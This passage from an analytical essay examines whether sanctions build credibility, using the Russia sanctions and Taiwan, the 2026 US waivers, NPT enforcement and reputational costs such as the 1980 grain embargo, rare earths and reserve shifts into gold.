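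This is the value of the business at risk. The actual loss would be smaller because firms would reroute some of the trade, and China would bear a large share of that loss. Even so, official trade statistics show that this would be a far larger commitment than any the senders took on over Russia.

| Sender | Goods trade with Russia in 2021 | Goods trade with China in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | About €250 billion | About €850 billion |
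| United States | About $36 billion | About $690 billion |

The EU traded more than three times as much with China as it had with Russia, and the United States traded about 19 times as much with China as it had with Russia. The United States, whose conduct matters most to Taiwan, had therefore given up less over Ukraine than the EU had. European governments showed that they could bear serious losses, but they did so over a war on their own continent.

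China could also hit back much harder than Russia. *Retaliation and Resilience*, a 2024 follow-up study by Rhodium Group and the Atlantic Council, concludes that an exchange of economic measures would badly damage the G7, China and the rest of the world. The South China Morning Post quotes the study's comparison with nuclear strategy. Judging whether a threat of sanctions deters, like judging whether a nuclear threat does, requires considering how the other side could still retaliate.

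Suppose Beijing thinks the maximum loss the senders would accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. Sanctioning Russia means a loss of 1, and sanctioning China would mean a loss of 5. Before 2022, Beijing would have put the chance of sanctions on China at 50%. Once the senders have sanctioned Russia, Beijing can rule out any maximum below 1, and the chance rises to 5 ÷ 9, or 56%. If they had refused to accept a loss of 1 for Ukraine, the chance would have fallen to zero. The numbers are again invented, but as with punishing a small state, following through against Russia mainly prevented a collapse in credibility.

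This assumes that the senders would accept the same loss for any cause, which is doubtful. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced computer chips, and Washington has cared about its security for decades, so the United States might well accept losses for Taiwan that it would not accept for Ukraine. War itself would also stop much of the trade with China, because companies would not send ships through a battle, so sanctions would add less to the senders' losses than the $3 trillion figure suggests. According to the 2024 study, governments would probably consider sanctions in a crisis despite the expense because war would be far worse.

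Both arguments give reasons to think sanctions on China are more likely, but neither depends on what happened to Russia. A Chinese planner could reach the same conclusions from geography and the location of chip factories. In an essay on the 2023 study, The Wire China expected the measures against Russia to be hard to repeat against China.

### The American waivers of 2026

In 2026 the United States began to relax the pressure while Russia was still fighting. It had allowed sales of Russian seaborne crude under a temporary waiver, which expired for the third time in June, according to *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (The Moscow Times, 2026). At the end of August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Russia's finance minister that there would be no economic relief "until the war is over", according to a person familiar with the talks cited in *US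 shuts down Russia's push for economic cooperation 'until war is over'* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026).

Less than six weeks later, on 9 October, the United States lifted sanctions on trade in Russian diesel, under a licence that runs until 7 April 2027 according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Минфин* (2026). It then extended a waiver for the oil company Lukoil into 2027, as Euronews' *US extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil giant Lukoil* (2026) reported.

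On 16 October President Trump waived most of a new sanctions law that he had signed the month before. The law would have put tariffs of up to 100% on all goods from the five largest importers of Russian crude oil or gas (Singh and Ward 2026, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*). Congress had allowed the president to waive the measures if he first sent it an explanation. Grozoubinski (2026), in *The Russian Sanctions Trump just Cancelled*, went through the law section by section and found that Trump had waived every part that would have had any effect.

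China, the largest buyer of Russian crude, would almost certainly have been one of the five importers. The waiver therefore sent Beijing a signal from a case that involved China directly. Washington had drafted a penalty that would have hit US trade with China, then dropped it two days before it was due to begin.

What Beijing should infer from the waiver depends on why Trump granted it. Singh and Ward mention two possible reasons. Americans were already paying more for fuel because of the war with Iran, and the midterm elections were weeks away. Trump had also been warming towards Russia and criticizing Ukraine's president. If the reason was fuel prices, the waiver suggests that the United States will not accept even a moderate loss, and a threat to sanction China looks much weaker. If the reason was sympathy for Moscow, the waiver is little evidence of how the United States would act in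 a dispute over Taiwan.

In *新闻分析丨特朗普放松对俄制裁为何在美引发巨大反弹* (2026), China's state news agency, Xinhua, cited unnamed analysts who said that the Trump administration eased sanctions on Russia mainly to hold down energy prices and win votes before the midterms. Xinhua doubted that this would work in time. Experts quoted by Schneid (2026), in *What Trump’s Waiver of New Russia Sanctions Means for Ukraine*, also expected only limited relief for American fuel buyers. If so, Washington gave up its threat to avoid a fairly small loss, which is worse for its reputation than doing so to avoid a large one.

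But Xinhua also reported strong opposition to the waiver from both parties in Congress, described hostility to Russia as a consensus in Washington, and said policy might reverse again after the elections. A Chinese official who believed this might expect the next president, or even the current one, to be tougher. In any case, an article for the public is poor evidence of what China's leaders think in private.

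Other observers mostly discussed Russia. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that Trump's waiver of Russia sanctions "sends the wrong message to the aggressor" (RFE/RL, *Ukrainian Officials Slam Trump's Waiver Of Russia Sanctions As Rubio Defends Move*). The foreign policy analyst Jennifer Kavanagh disagreed. She thought the waiver was unlikely to change Putin's calculations or the course of the war (Kavanagh 2026, *Trump's sanctions waiver is about America, not Russia*).

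Further relaxation remained possible. At the end of October, *ΗΠΑ και Ρωσία συζητούν νέα άρση κυρώσεων* (Κυριακίδου, 2026) reported that Washington and Moscow were discussing an end to American sanctions on Russia's state investment fund.

The European Commission, by contrast, proposed on 23 November to ban transactions with some 60 Russian banks and to act against third countries that help Russia evade sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency's *European Commission presents latest sanctions package against Russia*. UNN's *ЄС схвалив нові санкції проти росії та готує 22-й пакет* (2026) reported that European governments hoped to agree on the package by Christmas.

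Europe has now kept sanctions in place for years and without full American support, which protects its own reputation, perhaps more than anything it did in 2022. But Europe and America no longer show the unity that was supposed to impress China. Xinhua reported that the EU regretted the diesel decision and that President Emmanuel Macron of France saw it as a sign of division between the two. Sanctions on China would need both, since a company shut out of one market could turn to the other.

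### Why peace over Taiwan is weak evidence

China had not attacked Taiwan by December 2026, but this is weak evidence that the sanctions deterred it. It had not attacked in the decades before 2022 either, when no such example existed, so an attack was probably unlikely even without the sanctions.

If the sanctions on Russia cut the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan from 2% to 1% a year, they would be a great success. Yet the chance of five years without an attack would be about 95% with the sanctions and 90% without them. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the sanctions had this effect or none should, after five years without an attack, put the chance that they worked at 51%.

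China also saw Russia's large army fail to take a weaker neighbour's capital, and Western weapons help Ukraine hold out. Invading an island is harder than crossing a land border, so these military setbacks could easily have done more than the sanctions to make Chinese generals cautious.

Beijing may also think that it can get what it wants without fighting. Arab News' *Taiwan needs US weapons for self-defense as threat from China grows* (2026) reported in June that a $14 billion sale of American arms to Taiwan was in limbo after Trump discussed it with Xi "in great detail". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (2026) describes American policy towards Taiwan as in flux since the two leaders met in May. If China expects American support for Taiwan to weaken, it has a good reason to wait that doesn't depend on the sanctions on Russia.

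## Enforcement and the credibility of a treaty

When a state breaks a treaty, the way other states respond can change three reputations:

- the violator's reputation for keeping its word;
- the enforcer's reputation for resolve, if one state takes the lead in punishing;
- the treaty's reputation for being enforced, meaning what its members expect to happen to anyone who breaks it.

A single case can affect the reputations of the violator, the countries imposing sanctions and the treaty differently. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members, apart from five recognised nuclear powers, promise not to seek nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large weapons programme, some of it next to buildings they already visited. This made Iraq's promises much less credible. The United States and its partners strengthened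 their reputation for resolve by keeping sanctions in place for years. But the treaty's reputation suffered, because its inspectors had missed the programme and the sanctions had begun in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Another government could have concluded that Iraq would have escaped punishment for the programme if it hadn't invaded.

### Compliance without sanctions

Few treaties have any means of forcing members to comply. In *Reputation and International Law*, Guzman (2008) argues that states often comply anyway because a good record lets them make promises that others believe. A state known for breaking its word has to offer more to get the same agreement, or finds nobody willing to sign. According to Thompson, Guzman also expects states to fear retaliation and that others will stop complying in return, but he considers reputation the main reason they comply.

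States lose very little when they punish an unreliable government by refusing to sign treaties with it. They are protecting themselves, and would refuse even if no other government did. Sanctions differ because the sender gives up trade that it wanted to keep. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, suggest a way to tell distrust from coercion. Governments that distrust a violator cut cooperation where its next broken promise would hurt them most, while governments that want to coerce it cut cooperation where this will hurt the violator most. When the United States threatened to keep China out of the World Trade Organization over human rights, it did not also try to exclude China from environmental or arms agreements, so it was probably not worried about China's reliability in general.

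Downs and Jones also doubt that breaking one treaty damages a state's reputation everywhere. Suppose a state values a trade treaty at 10 and a fishing treaty at 2, and a recession raises the cost of complying with each by 3. The state breaks the fishing treaty and keeps the trade treaty. Its trading partners have no reason to worry, because they can see that it hardly valued the fishing treaty. If it had broken the trade treaty, its fishing partners would have had good reason to expect the same. Downs and Jones argue that the damage spreads only to agreements that are exposed to similar changes in cost and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. States therefore have several reputations. In fields such as trade, reputation protects powerful states the most, because other states tend to value agreements with powerful states highly and are slower to break them.

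A 2016 survey experiment supports part of this. Americans read that South Korea had either kept or broken a treaty on prisoners of war. Reading about a violation made them about 23 percentage points less confident that South Korea would keep a new treaty protecting historical artefacts in wartime. They were about 5 points less confident still about a new treaty on prisoners. The loss of confidence was greatest in the original field, as Downs and Jones would expect, but much of it extended to a related one.

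Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, asks how much governments care about losses that fall on the state. Suppose a country gains 6 now by violating a treaty but loses 2 a year for ten years in forgone agreements. Its net loss is 14. A government that expects to leave office in two years is in office for only 4 of the 20 lost, so it gains by violating. Its successor may also be able to repair the damage, since other states know that a new government can have different aims. Brewster adds that scholars can use reputation to explain any outcome. If a state complies, they can say it valued its reputation, and if it violates, they can say the damage must have been small.

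Guzman thought that reputation would rarely be strong enough to affect arms agreements or the laws of war, where states have more at stake. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, replies that Guzman counted only the treaties a violator would lose. A state that breaks a security agreement also looks dangerous. Other states may ally against it, its rivals may arm, and governments may refuse it informal help such as the use of their bases or airspace. Because everyone can see what a treaty prohibits, other states can also agree more easily that they should respond to a violation.

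Blandford's examples include the Soviet Union, whose violations of its wartime agreements with the Allies helped unite the countries that sided with America in the Cold War. The effect of the broken promises is hard to separate from that of the Soviet army, which would have frightened neighbouring countries even if Moscow had promised nothing. Blandford accepts that arming or using force is threatening in itself. His better answer to Brewster is that the same people have long held power in several of the countries that most worry the West.

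### Evidence from government debt

The best evidence that a reputation for keeping promises works comes from lending. Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) studies loans to governments over three centuries. Lenders cannot easily seize a foreign government's property, so they have to judge whether it will choose to repay.

Tomz found that investors charged new government borrowers more interest than established ones with good records, and that the difference shrank as the new borrowers kept paying. A default damaged a government's standing with investors less during a general crisis than in good times, and governments that unexpectedly kept paying through the Depression of the 1930s improved their standing.

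Tomz also tested whether fear of punishment could explain repayment, and found little sign that creditors' governments used warships or trade sanctions to collect these debts. His evidence is stronger than most evidence on resolve because he measured beliefs through prices and examined the main alternative explanations.

Debt is an unusually favourable case for reputation, however, because investors risk their own money and so study a borrower's past closely, and because the next loan resembles the last one. This evidence also fits Brewster's objection, since investors revise their opinion when a new government changes how a country treats its debts. The evidence concerns the reputation of the borrower, which made the promise, and does not show that a state gains credibility by punishing a defaulter.

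### Who pays for enforcement

According to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, neither the NPT nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects its members' nuclear sites, has the power to enforce the treaty, so individual governments have to do it. Blandford explains that Guzman thought governments would often fail to enforce it, because sanctions hurt the states that impose them and each state would rather let the others impose them.

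Economists call enforcement a public good problem because every member benefits from it, including those that contribute nothing. Suppose a treaty has ten members, and punishing a violator would preserve deterrence worth 3 to each of them. Any one member could punish the violator at a cost of 5. The members would gain 30 in total, but none acts alone, because it would pay 5 for a benefit of 3. They could share the cost at 0.5 each, but each would be tempted to contribute nothing and let the others pay slightly more.

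One member's concern for its reputation can solve the problem. Suppose the most powerful member has many other disputes, and looking resolute in them is worth another 4. Punishing now gains it 7 and loses it 5, so it acts alone and the others benefit without having to punish. This member resembles the hegemon that Alt and colleagues describe. American sanctions against nuclear programmes, which Miller credits with deterring new programmes, also depended mostly on American law and interests.

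This arrangement makes the treaty depend on the leading state's other interests. The leader gains the extra 4 only if the governments it wants to impress are watching and would read inaction as weakness, so it may punish a rival's public defiance but overlook an ally's quiet violation. Other states also learn more about the leader than about the treaty. If they see nine members keep trading with the violator, they may expect punishment from the leader again but not from the rest. The treaty would then lose most of its force if the leader changed its policy or broke the rules itself.

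### Which violators states punish

Besides the five recognised nuclear powers, 18 states have sought nuclear weapons since 1940, nine of them while they belonged to the NPT. In *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, Kaplow examined why other governments punished some of these states and overlooked others. For each year from 1957 to 2001, he paired every state that had nuclear weapons or a programme with every government that might have punished it. He recorded whether that government threatened or imposed sanctions on strategic goods, and whether it considered attacking the state's nuclear sites.

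Both responses were rare. Governments threatened or imposed sanctions in about 0.6% of the cases and considered an attack in about 0.1%.

| Feature of the state seeking or holding nuclear weapons | Sanctions were |
|---|---|
| It belonged to the NPT | More likely |
| It had joined many of the other nuclear agreements open to it | Less likely |
| Its record of joining such agreements resembled the enforcer's | Less likely |
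| It usually voted with the enforcer at the United Nations | Less likely |
| Its programme had been running for a long time | More likely |
| It bordered the enforcer | More likely |

The effect of NPT membership supports the view that breaking a promise is worse than never having made one. Kaplow's estimates imply that belonging to the treaty multiplied a state's odds of being sanctioned by four to eight, holding its other memberships constant. But joining the many lesser agreements on nuclear safety, inspection and trade made sanctions less likely. Where there was a real risk of sanctions, a state with a strong record of support for these agreements was about nine percentage points less likely to be sanctioned than one with a weak record.

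Kaplow explains that a government with a strong record looks easier to persuade by diplomacy, and less dangerous if persuasion fails. Each enforcer may therefore be acting sensibly, but the combined result is worse for the treaty. Members see similar violations treated differently, and a government that plans to cheat could first protect itself by signing every minor agreement. The estimates also rest on few cases. Only 11 states faced sanctions of this kind, and the response to India's and Pakistan's tests in 1998 accounts for another result, a surprising tendency of democracies to sanction each other.

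### How one violation leads to another

A violation can weaken a treaty even if nobody doubts the enforcer's resolve. In arms control, each member gives up a weapon on the understanding that others will do the same. The more members cheat, the less the others gain from complying. Human rights treaties mostly don't work this way, since a government doesn't make itself safer by torturing its own citizens when another government tortures theirs.

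Members differ in how many violations they will tolerate. Suppose a treaty has ten members, and one of them violates it whatever the others do. A second member complies only if nobody else violates it, a third tolerates one violator, a fourth tolerates two, and so on. The first member's violation leads the second to violate the treaty, those two violations lead the third to do the same, and eventually all ten are violating it. If the third member and all the later ones tolerated at least two violators, only the first two members would violate the treaty.

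Kaplow (2014), in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, tested this idea on NPT members from 1968 to 2010. He measured the treaty's recent record by how much the number of members seeking nuclear weapons had changed over three years. For states that already had strong reasons to want these weapons, a shift from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one raised the chance of having a programme by about 25 percentage points. The shift had little effect on most other members.

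States might also have been responding to a dangerous neighbour rather than to the treaty's condition. Kaplow controlled for whether a state's rival had a nuclear programme, and then counted only violations outside the state's own region. The relationship held in both tests. The regional test also addresses the concern that a state's own programme helped to create the trend that seemed to explain it. A worsening record affected NPT members more than non-members, although both groups should have feared their neighbours equally.

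The effect appeared only after about a quarter of the members had accepted full inspections. With weak inspections, members could not tell whether a clean record meant full compliance or undetected violations. Better inspections therefore make a clean record more reassuring and a record of violations more damaging.

Kaplow did not measure whether punishing violators made a difference. He thinks harsh responses were too rare to distort his results, so his evidence concerns members' trust in one another more than their fear of sanctions. Punishment can restore that trust if it makes the violator comply again, but if the violator keeps its weapon, the enforcer may look resolute while the other members still have one more nuclear power to worry about.

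### Announcing a violation

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that exposing violations can weaken a treaty, contrary to the usual assumption that it strengthens one. Governments that learn others are cheating may conclude that the rule matters less than they thought and that breaking it will do little harm to their reputations. A government that feels directly threatened by the violation may also break the rule to defend itself. A state that wants to protect the treaty therefore has reason to hide a violation it cannot reverse if other states are likely to break the rule too.

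American policy on nuclear weapons after 1967 largely fits this. Using declassified documents and other sources, Carnegie and Carson found that the United States hid what it knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, because it thought it could not stop them and feared that other countries would imitate them. It shared or publicised its information in eight other cases. In 1975, for example, it found that South Korea was moving towards a nuclear weapon. It spoke to countries that might supply equipment, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to withhold loans and military aid. South Korea suspended the programme the following year.

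Israel had not joined the NPT, but American officials feared that news of an Israeli bomb would weaken the treaty while many states were still deciding whether to sign. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." President Richard Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed that year to keep Israel's status secret.

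These documents show that American officials feared publicity would cause more violations, but they do not prove that it would have. Officials also had other reasons for silence, such as laws that would have forced them to sanction a friendly government. But India and Iraq were not American allies, so the wish to protect allies cannot explain every case.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why an announced but unpunished violation can do so much damage. Suppose members think there is a 70% chance that their treaty is serious, in which case nine out of ten proven violations are punished, and a 30% chance that it is a dead letter, in which case only one in ten is.

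| What members learn | Chance that the treaty is serious | Chance that the next proven violation brings punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 66% |
| A rumour of an unpunished violation, which they think is 30% likely to be true | 55% | 54% |
| Proof of a violation that others punished | 95% | 86% |
| Proof of a violation that nobody punished | 21% | 26% |

With the payoffs used earlier, a state will not break the treaty if it thinks punishment is more likely than not. After the rumour of a violation, states are still barely deterred. If the violation is proven and goes unpunished, they no longer are, but if it is punished, the treaty deters them more strongly than it did before anyone broke it.

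The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests, which were impossible to hide, but it had waived nearly all the sanctions by the end of that year. Neither country belonged to the NPT, yet the weak response made some members, including Japan, doubt the wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. If a government punishes a violator privately, other states do not learn that violations bring punishment. The secret may also come out, and members would then discover both the violation and the decision to tolerate it. If they suspect that the best-informed state hides what it finds, they can no longer take its silence as a sign that others are complying. Exposing a violation can also lead members to strengthen inspections. After Iraq's violations were exposed, the IAEA gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

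Treaty members can avoid suspicion of a cover-up by requiring independent inspectors to report every violation they find. But the inspectors would then announce violations whether or not anyone was ready to respond, so members would need to agree on the penalties, and on who will pay for them, before the first report arrives. This would also apply to any AI agreement with such inspectors.

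## The opposite reputation: an unreliable economic partner

When a government stops selling to a violator, its other customers learn that it carries out its threats. They also learn that it will stop selling for political reasons, so the sender can lose business with countries that never meant to break any rule.

Like sanctions, banning food exports to hold down prices at home damages a state's reputation for reliability. It gives foreign buyers a reason to find a second supplier, build up stocks or produce the food themselves, all of which cost money.

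### How following through can weaken the next threat

Suppose a cutoff would cost a buyer 100, or only 20 if it also had a second supplier. Keeping the second supplier costs an extra 3 a year. If *q* is the yearly chance of a cutoff, the second supplier is worth having if

*q* × 80 > 3,

which means if *q* is above 3.75%. If the buyer sees the sender sanction somebody else and raises its estimate from 1% to 5%, it finds a second supplier.

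The sender can then threaten this buyer with a loss of only 20, so its threats may deter the buyer less even though they have become more believable.

China's preparations for sanctions over Taiwan work in the same way, but the sender expected trouble from China. A sender seen as an unreliable partner also loses sales and influence in countries it did not mean to threaten. The loss comes slowly because new mines and ports take years to build, so the leaders who impose the sanctions may have left office before it happens. It can also outlast the distrust that caused it. Argentine farmers who plant more corn for a buyer that the United States turned away will still compete with American farmers after the embargo ends.

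### American grain after 1980

President Carter's grain embargo against the Soviet Union lasted from January 1980 to April 1981. According to the CIA's *USSR* (1981), Moscow replaced about half of the 17 million tons that Washington withheld. Argentina refused to cooperate with the embargo, and its grain sales to the Soviet Union rose from 1.4 million to 5.1 million tons in a year.

The American share of the Soviet market fell at once, according to figures in *USSR Agricultural Trade* (Zeimetz 1991), compiled for the US Department of Agriculture.

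| Years | American share of Soviet grain imports |
|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 58% |
| 1980 | 21% |
| 1981–83 | 24% |
| 1984–85 | 37% |
| 1986 | 10% |
| 1988 | 47% |

The Soviet Union also signed long-term agreements with other suppliers. Argentina was to sell it 4.5 million tons of grain and soybeans a year, and Canada 25 million tons of grain over five years.

The embargo clearly caused the fall in 1980, but it explains less of what followed. Zeimetz thinks the American share would probably have shrunk anyway, because relations had worsened, exporters were producing more than the world wanted and the dollar had risen. The low point came in 1986, when Moscow was complaining about American prices. The recovery came after Washington began to subsidize wheat sales by an average of $30 a ton, which was enough to overcome any remaining distrust. The subsidies had cost more than $700 million by 1991.

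The effect on American exports to the whole world is harder to find. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture* (1986) concluded that the embargo rerouted trade but barely changed its level. It attributed the farm crisis of the 1980s to recession, high interest rates and the strong dollar.

This conclusion depends partly on how easily buyers switch suppliers. *Supplier Substitutability by Importers* (Abbott, Paarlberg and Patterson, 1988) estimated the loss in 1980 with two models. In the first, buyers treat all countries' grain as equivalent and choose whichever is cheapest to ship. The estimated loss is then only $98 million in exports, because the United States could sell to the customers that Argentina and Canada had left. In the second, buyers are slow to change suppliers, and the estimated loss is $1.25 billion. Actual price changes fell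 between the two models' predictions. Both estimates cover only one year, so they leave out any customers who left later because they no longer trusted American supply.

In *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo* (2018), Zulauf, Coppess and colleagues suspect that this later loss was larger than economists assumed. The embargo was the fourth American restriction on farm exports in seven years. Nearly four decades later, American corn and wheat exports had never really exceeded their early-1980s levels, although world trade had grown greatly.

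But soybeans don't fit this explanation well. Washington banned soybean exports to every country in the summer of 1973, which should have worried buyers more than an embargo on one rival. The Soviet Union bought none in 1974 and turned to Brazil the next year, yet by 1979 the United States was supplying almost all of its soybean imports. American soybean exports reached a record in 2016. Corn exports have also passed their old peak since Zulauf and colleagues wrote, reaching about 70 million tons in the 2020 crop year.

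Zulauf and colleagues mention another way the embargo may have done lasting harm. To compensate farmers, Washington raised its price supports for corn and wheat, which kept prices high enough for foreign competitors to expand. This harm would have occurred even if no buyer had thought worse of the United States. The evidence for a lasting loss of trust is therefore weak outside the Soviet market.

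### Rare earths

During a dispute over the Senkaku Islands in 2010, China held up exports to Japan of rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. The following year a Japanese state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian mining company. Over the next decade Japan reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

China lost business as a result, but Japan still depended on Chinese rare earths, as China's restrictions after Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan showed. Japan had diversified its supply of the common rare earths much more than its supply of scarcer ones such as yttrium.

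A dominant supplier can also make diversification unprofitable. Rare-earth prices soared after 2010 and then collapsed, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Even buyers who remembered the cutoff preferred cheap Chinese metal to more expensive supplies that would have protected them from another one.

China's wider restrictions of 2025 brought a stronger response. That July, the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, the mine's new owner, a minimum price for ten years, so that another price collapse could not ruin it. If other governments do the same, China could lose far more of the market after its second round of restrictions than it did after the first. But new refineries take years to build, and until they open, the restrictions give China as much leverage as before.

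### Gold and the dollar after 2022

The freezing of Russia's reserves showed central banks that they could lose access to money they held abroad. Gold in a country's own vault is safe from this. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year on average from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025, according to European Central Bank (ECB) figures in Xinhua's *Gold surpasses U.S. Treasuries, euro in global official reserves* (2026). Kitco's *Euro fails to nab big market share from dollar* (2026) notes that even the 2025 figure is well above the levels before Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

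By the end of 2025 gold made up 27% of official reserves, ahead of American government bonds at 22%. Most of the change came from the price of gold rather than from a flight from the dollar. Central banks hold more than 36,000 tonnes, according to The Northern Miner's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries in global reserve shift* (2026), so buying 850 tonnes increased their holdings by about 2.4%. At constant prices, that would raise a share of 20% by less than half a percentage point. Dollar assets of all kinds still made up 42% of reserves.

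The dollar's share of currency reserves, which exclude gold, has changed little recently. It fell from 57.8% to 56.3% in the second quarter of 2025, but the IMF's *Dollar’s Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter* (2025) attributes nearly all of this to a weaker dollar rather than to central banks selling dollars. The share rose from 56.4% to 57.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IMF data in Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month* (2026).

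Sanctions seem to affect which reserves some countries hold. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, find that financial sanctions by the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan are associated with a higher share of gold in reserves. There is some evidence that the effect is larger when several senders act together, because a country that fears only US sanctions can move into euros or yen. According to the ECB, five of the ten largest yearly increases in gold's share since 1999 were in countries that faced sanctions at around that time.

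These findings mostly concern countries that were under sanctions, and they offer less evidence about countries that only observed them. The largest gold buyer in 2025 was Poland, with 102 tonnes compared with China's official 27, according to the Hungarian think tank HIIA's *The Geopolitical Revaluation of Gold* (2026). Poland belongs to the coalition that froze Russia's money and has little reason to fear the same treatment. It borders Ukraine and Russian territory, so it may want gold in case of war.

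Central banks have stayed with the dollar mainly because they have few good alternatives. A currency becomes more useful as more people use it. A central bank that holds dollars can pay for almost any import and sell billions of dollars' worth of bonds in a day. If it switches to another currency alone, it loses these advantages. Euro-area governments also froze Russia's reserves, and the euro's share of currency reserves fell to 20.2% in 2025. China limits how freely money can leave the country. Gold is also risky, since its price fell significantly in the first half of 2026 (Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner, 2026).

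The same network effect could work against the dollar if many countries left together, because each departure would make it less useful to those that stayed. The reserve figures show no such exodus yet, but they do show that a sender can look unreliable and still lose few partners if leaving is expensive enough.

### Chips

Most of the losses that Crosignani and colleagues measured among American suppliers came directly from the export controls on China. A loss of reputation would appear as a fall in sales that the US government still allows.

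Crosignani and colleagues found some losses of this kind. When the controls covered an American supplier's Chinese customer, the supplier's relationships with Chinese firms that were not covered also became more likely to end. But the suppliers may have ended many of these relationships themselves, fearing that Washington would restrict those firms next.

Nvidia's H20 chip is a more revealing example. Nvidia designed it to be weak enough to sell in China under American rules. Washington blocked it anyway in April 2025, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. Washington allowed sales again that summer, but the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying. H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

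A buyer that had just seen Washington change the rules twice in four months had good reason to prefer a Chinese chip, even a worse one. But the Chinese government had been trying to build a domestic chip industry for years before the controls, and it benefits when Chinese companies have to buy from it. The controls probably sped up a substitution that China already wanted, though nobody can say by how much.

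### Trade with countries that are not involved

If sanctions damage a sender's reputation generally, the sender should also export less to countries it has never sanctioned. *Back to Sender* (Gammadigbe, 2025) tested this using data on trade among 191 countries from 1960 to 2021. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors, to test whether a country's exports to states it had not sanctioned changed with the number of states it had sanctioned.

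The sender's exports to countries it has not sanctioned rise at first, perhaps because its firms take over markets that the sanctioned countries have lost. Once the sender has sanctioned 87 countries, each additional country it sanctions reduces those exports. The turning point comes sooner for the kinds of sanctions that should worry customers most, at 28 countries for trade sanctions and 51 for financial ones. Gammadigbe suggests that other countries may fear being sanctioned next, or may boycott a sender they think unjust.

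The turning point is easy to misread, because it marks where exports stop rising and not where the sender starts to lose overall. In his main model, sanctioning *n* countries changes the logarithm of exports to the others by

0.01044*n* − 0.00006*n*².

At 87 countries, this makes exports about 57% higher than with no sanctions. At 148, the number the United States had reached in 2008, exports are about a fifth below that peak but still 26% higher than with none. Sanctions seem unlikely to increase a country's other exports by half, so the estimate probably also reflects other characteristics of countries that impose many sanctions.

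The evidence for the decline comes largely from the United States, the only country to have sanctioned more than 87 others. Its total jumped from 60 in 2002 because it sanctioned states that had signed the treaty creating the International Criminal Court. Its share of world exports fell from 12% to 8% over the same six years, but China had just joined the World Trade Organization and was taking market share from all other exporters. The study therefore makes a general loss of trust plausible but doesn't show that it is large.

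### Being a reliable partner in sanctions

Keeping sanctions in place can also make a government look more reliable to its sanctioning partners. Each partner risks giving up a market that the others then take. In a model by Walentek, two sellers compete for the target's market, and if only one imposes sanctions, the other becomes a monopolist. Cooperation can still be worthwhile if states choose partners based on how those partners treated earlier ones. For this to work, the chance that a state knows a partner's record must exceed the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit. If the cost is 2 and the benefit is 5, for example, that chance must be above 40%.

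Walentek tested this on 1,325 sanctions and threats between 1945 and 2005, of which 285 involved several senders. He scored each leading sender by how firmly it had stuck to up to five of its previous sanctions. Senders with moderate or strong records were more likely to lead a coalition. Those with weak records could partly make up for them through long membership in international organizations.

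This matters because, in his data, sanctions by several countries succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 35% for a single sender. But a government may stick to its sanctions because its allies agree with them, and that agreement would also make the next coalition easier to form.

The grain embargo shows how a leading sender can lose its partners' trust. Washington had promised the other exporters not to increase its sales to their traditional customers while the embargo lasted. It then signed a grain agreement with China, which, according to the CIA, Canada and Australia regarded as a breach of that promise. By early 1981 allied support for the embargo was collapsing. Lifting the embargo pleased Soviet buyers and American farmers but gave the allies another reason to hesitate the next time Washington asked them to give up a market.

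### When the two reputations conflict

Whether sanctions frighten an innocent customer depends on why it thinks the sender imposed them. In the earlier calculation about compliance and relief, *v* was the chance of sanctions for a state that violates and *w* the chance for one that complies. A buyer that intends to comply cares only about *w*. If punishing a violator raises *v* from 50% to 80% and leaves *w* at 1%, the sender gains a reputation for resolve without losing its reputation for reliability, and this buyer has no reason to pay for a second supplier.

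The two reputations conflict when the punishment also raises *w*. This can happen if the offence is vague, if the sender alone decides who is guilty, if its own industries profit from the sanctions, or if the sanctions continue after the target has complied. The American sanctions over the International Criminal Court punished states for joining a treaty, so a government could not have avoided them by keeping its existing promises. *U.S. Sanctions and the Global South* (Custer, 2024) adds that other countries find it easier to oppose American sanctions when the United Nations Security Council has not approved them.

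The grain trade offers some evidence that written commitments help. Carter honoured the 1975 grain agreement during the embargo, but no agreement covered soybeans. Washington cancelled soybean contracts for more than 700,000 tons, and America's share of the soybean market fell even more steeply than its share of the grain market. When Washington later hesitated to renew the grain agreement, Soviet corn purchases between March and June 1983 fell to 6% of their level a year earlier. They resumed after the two governments signed a new five-year agreement in July. Moscow may have been holding back to put pressure on Washington, but if so, it still wanted the commitment.

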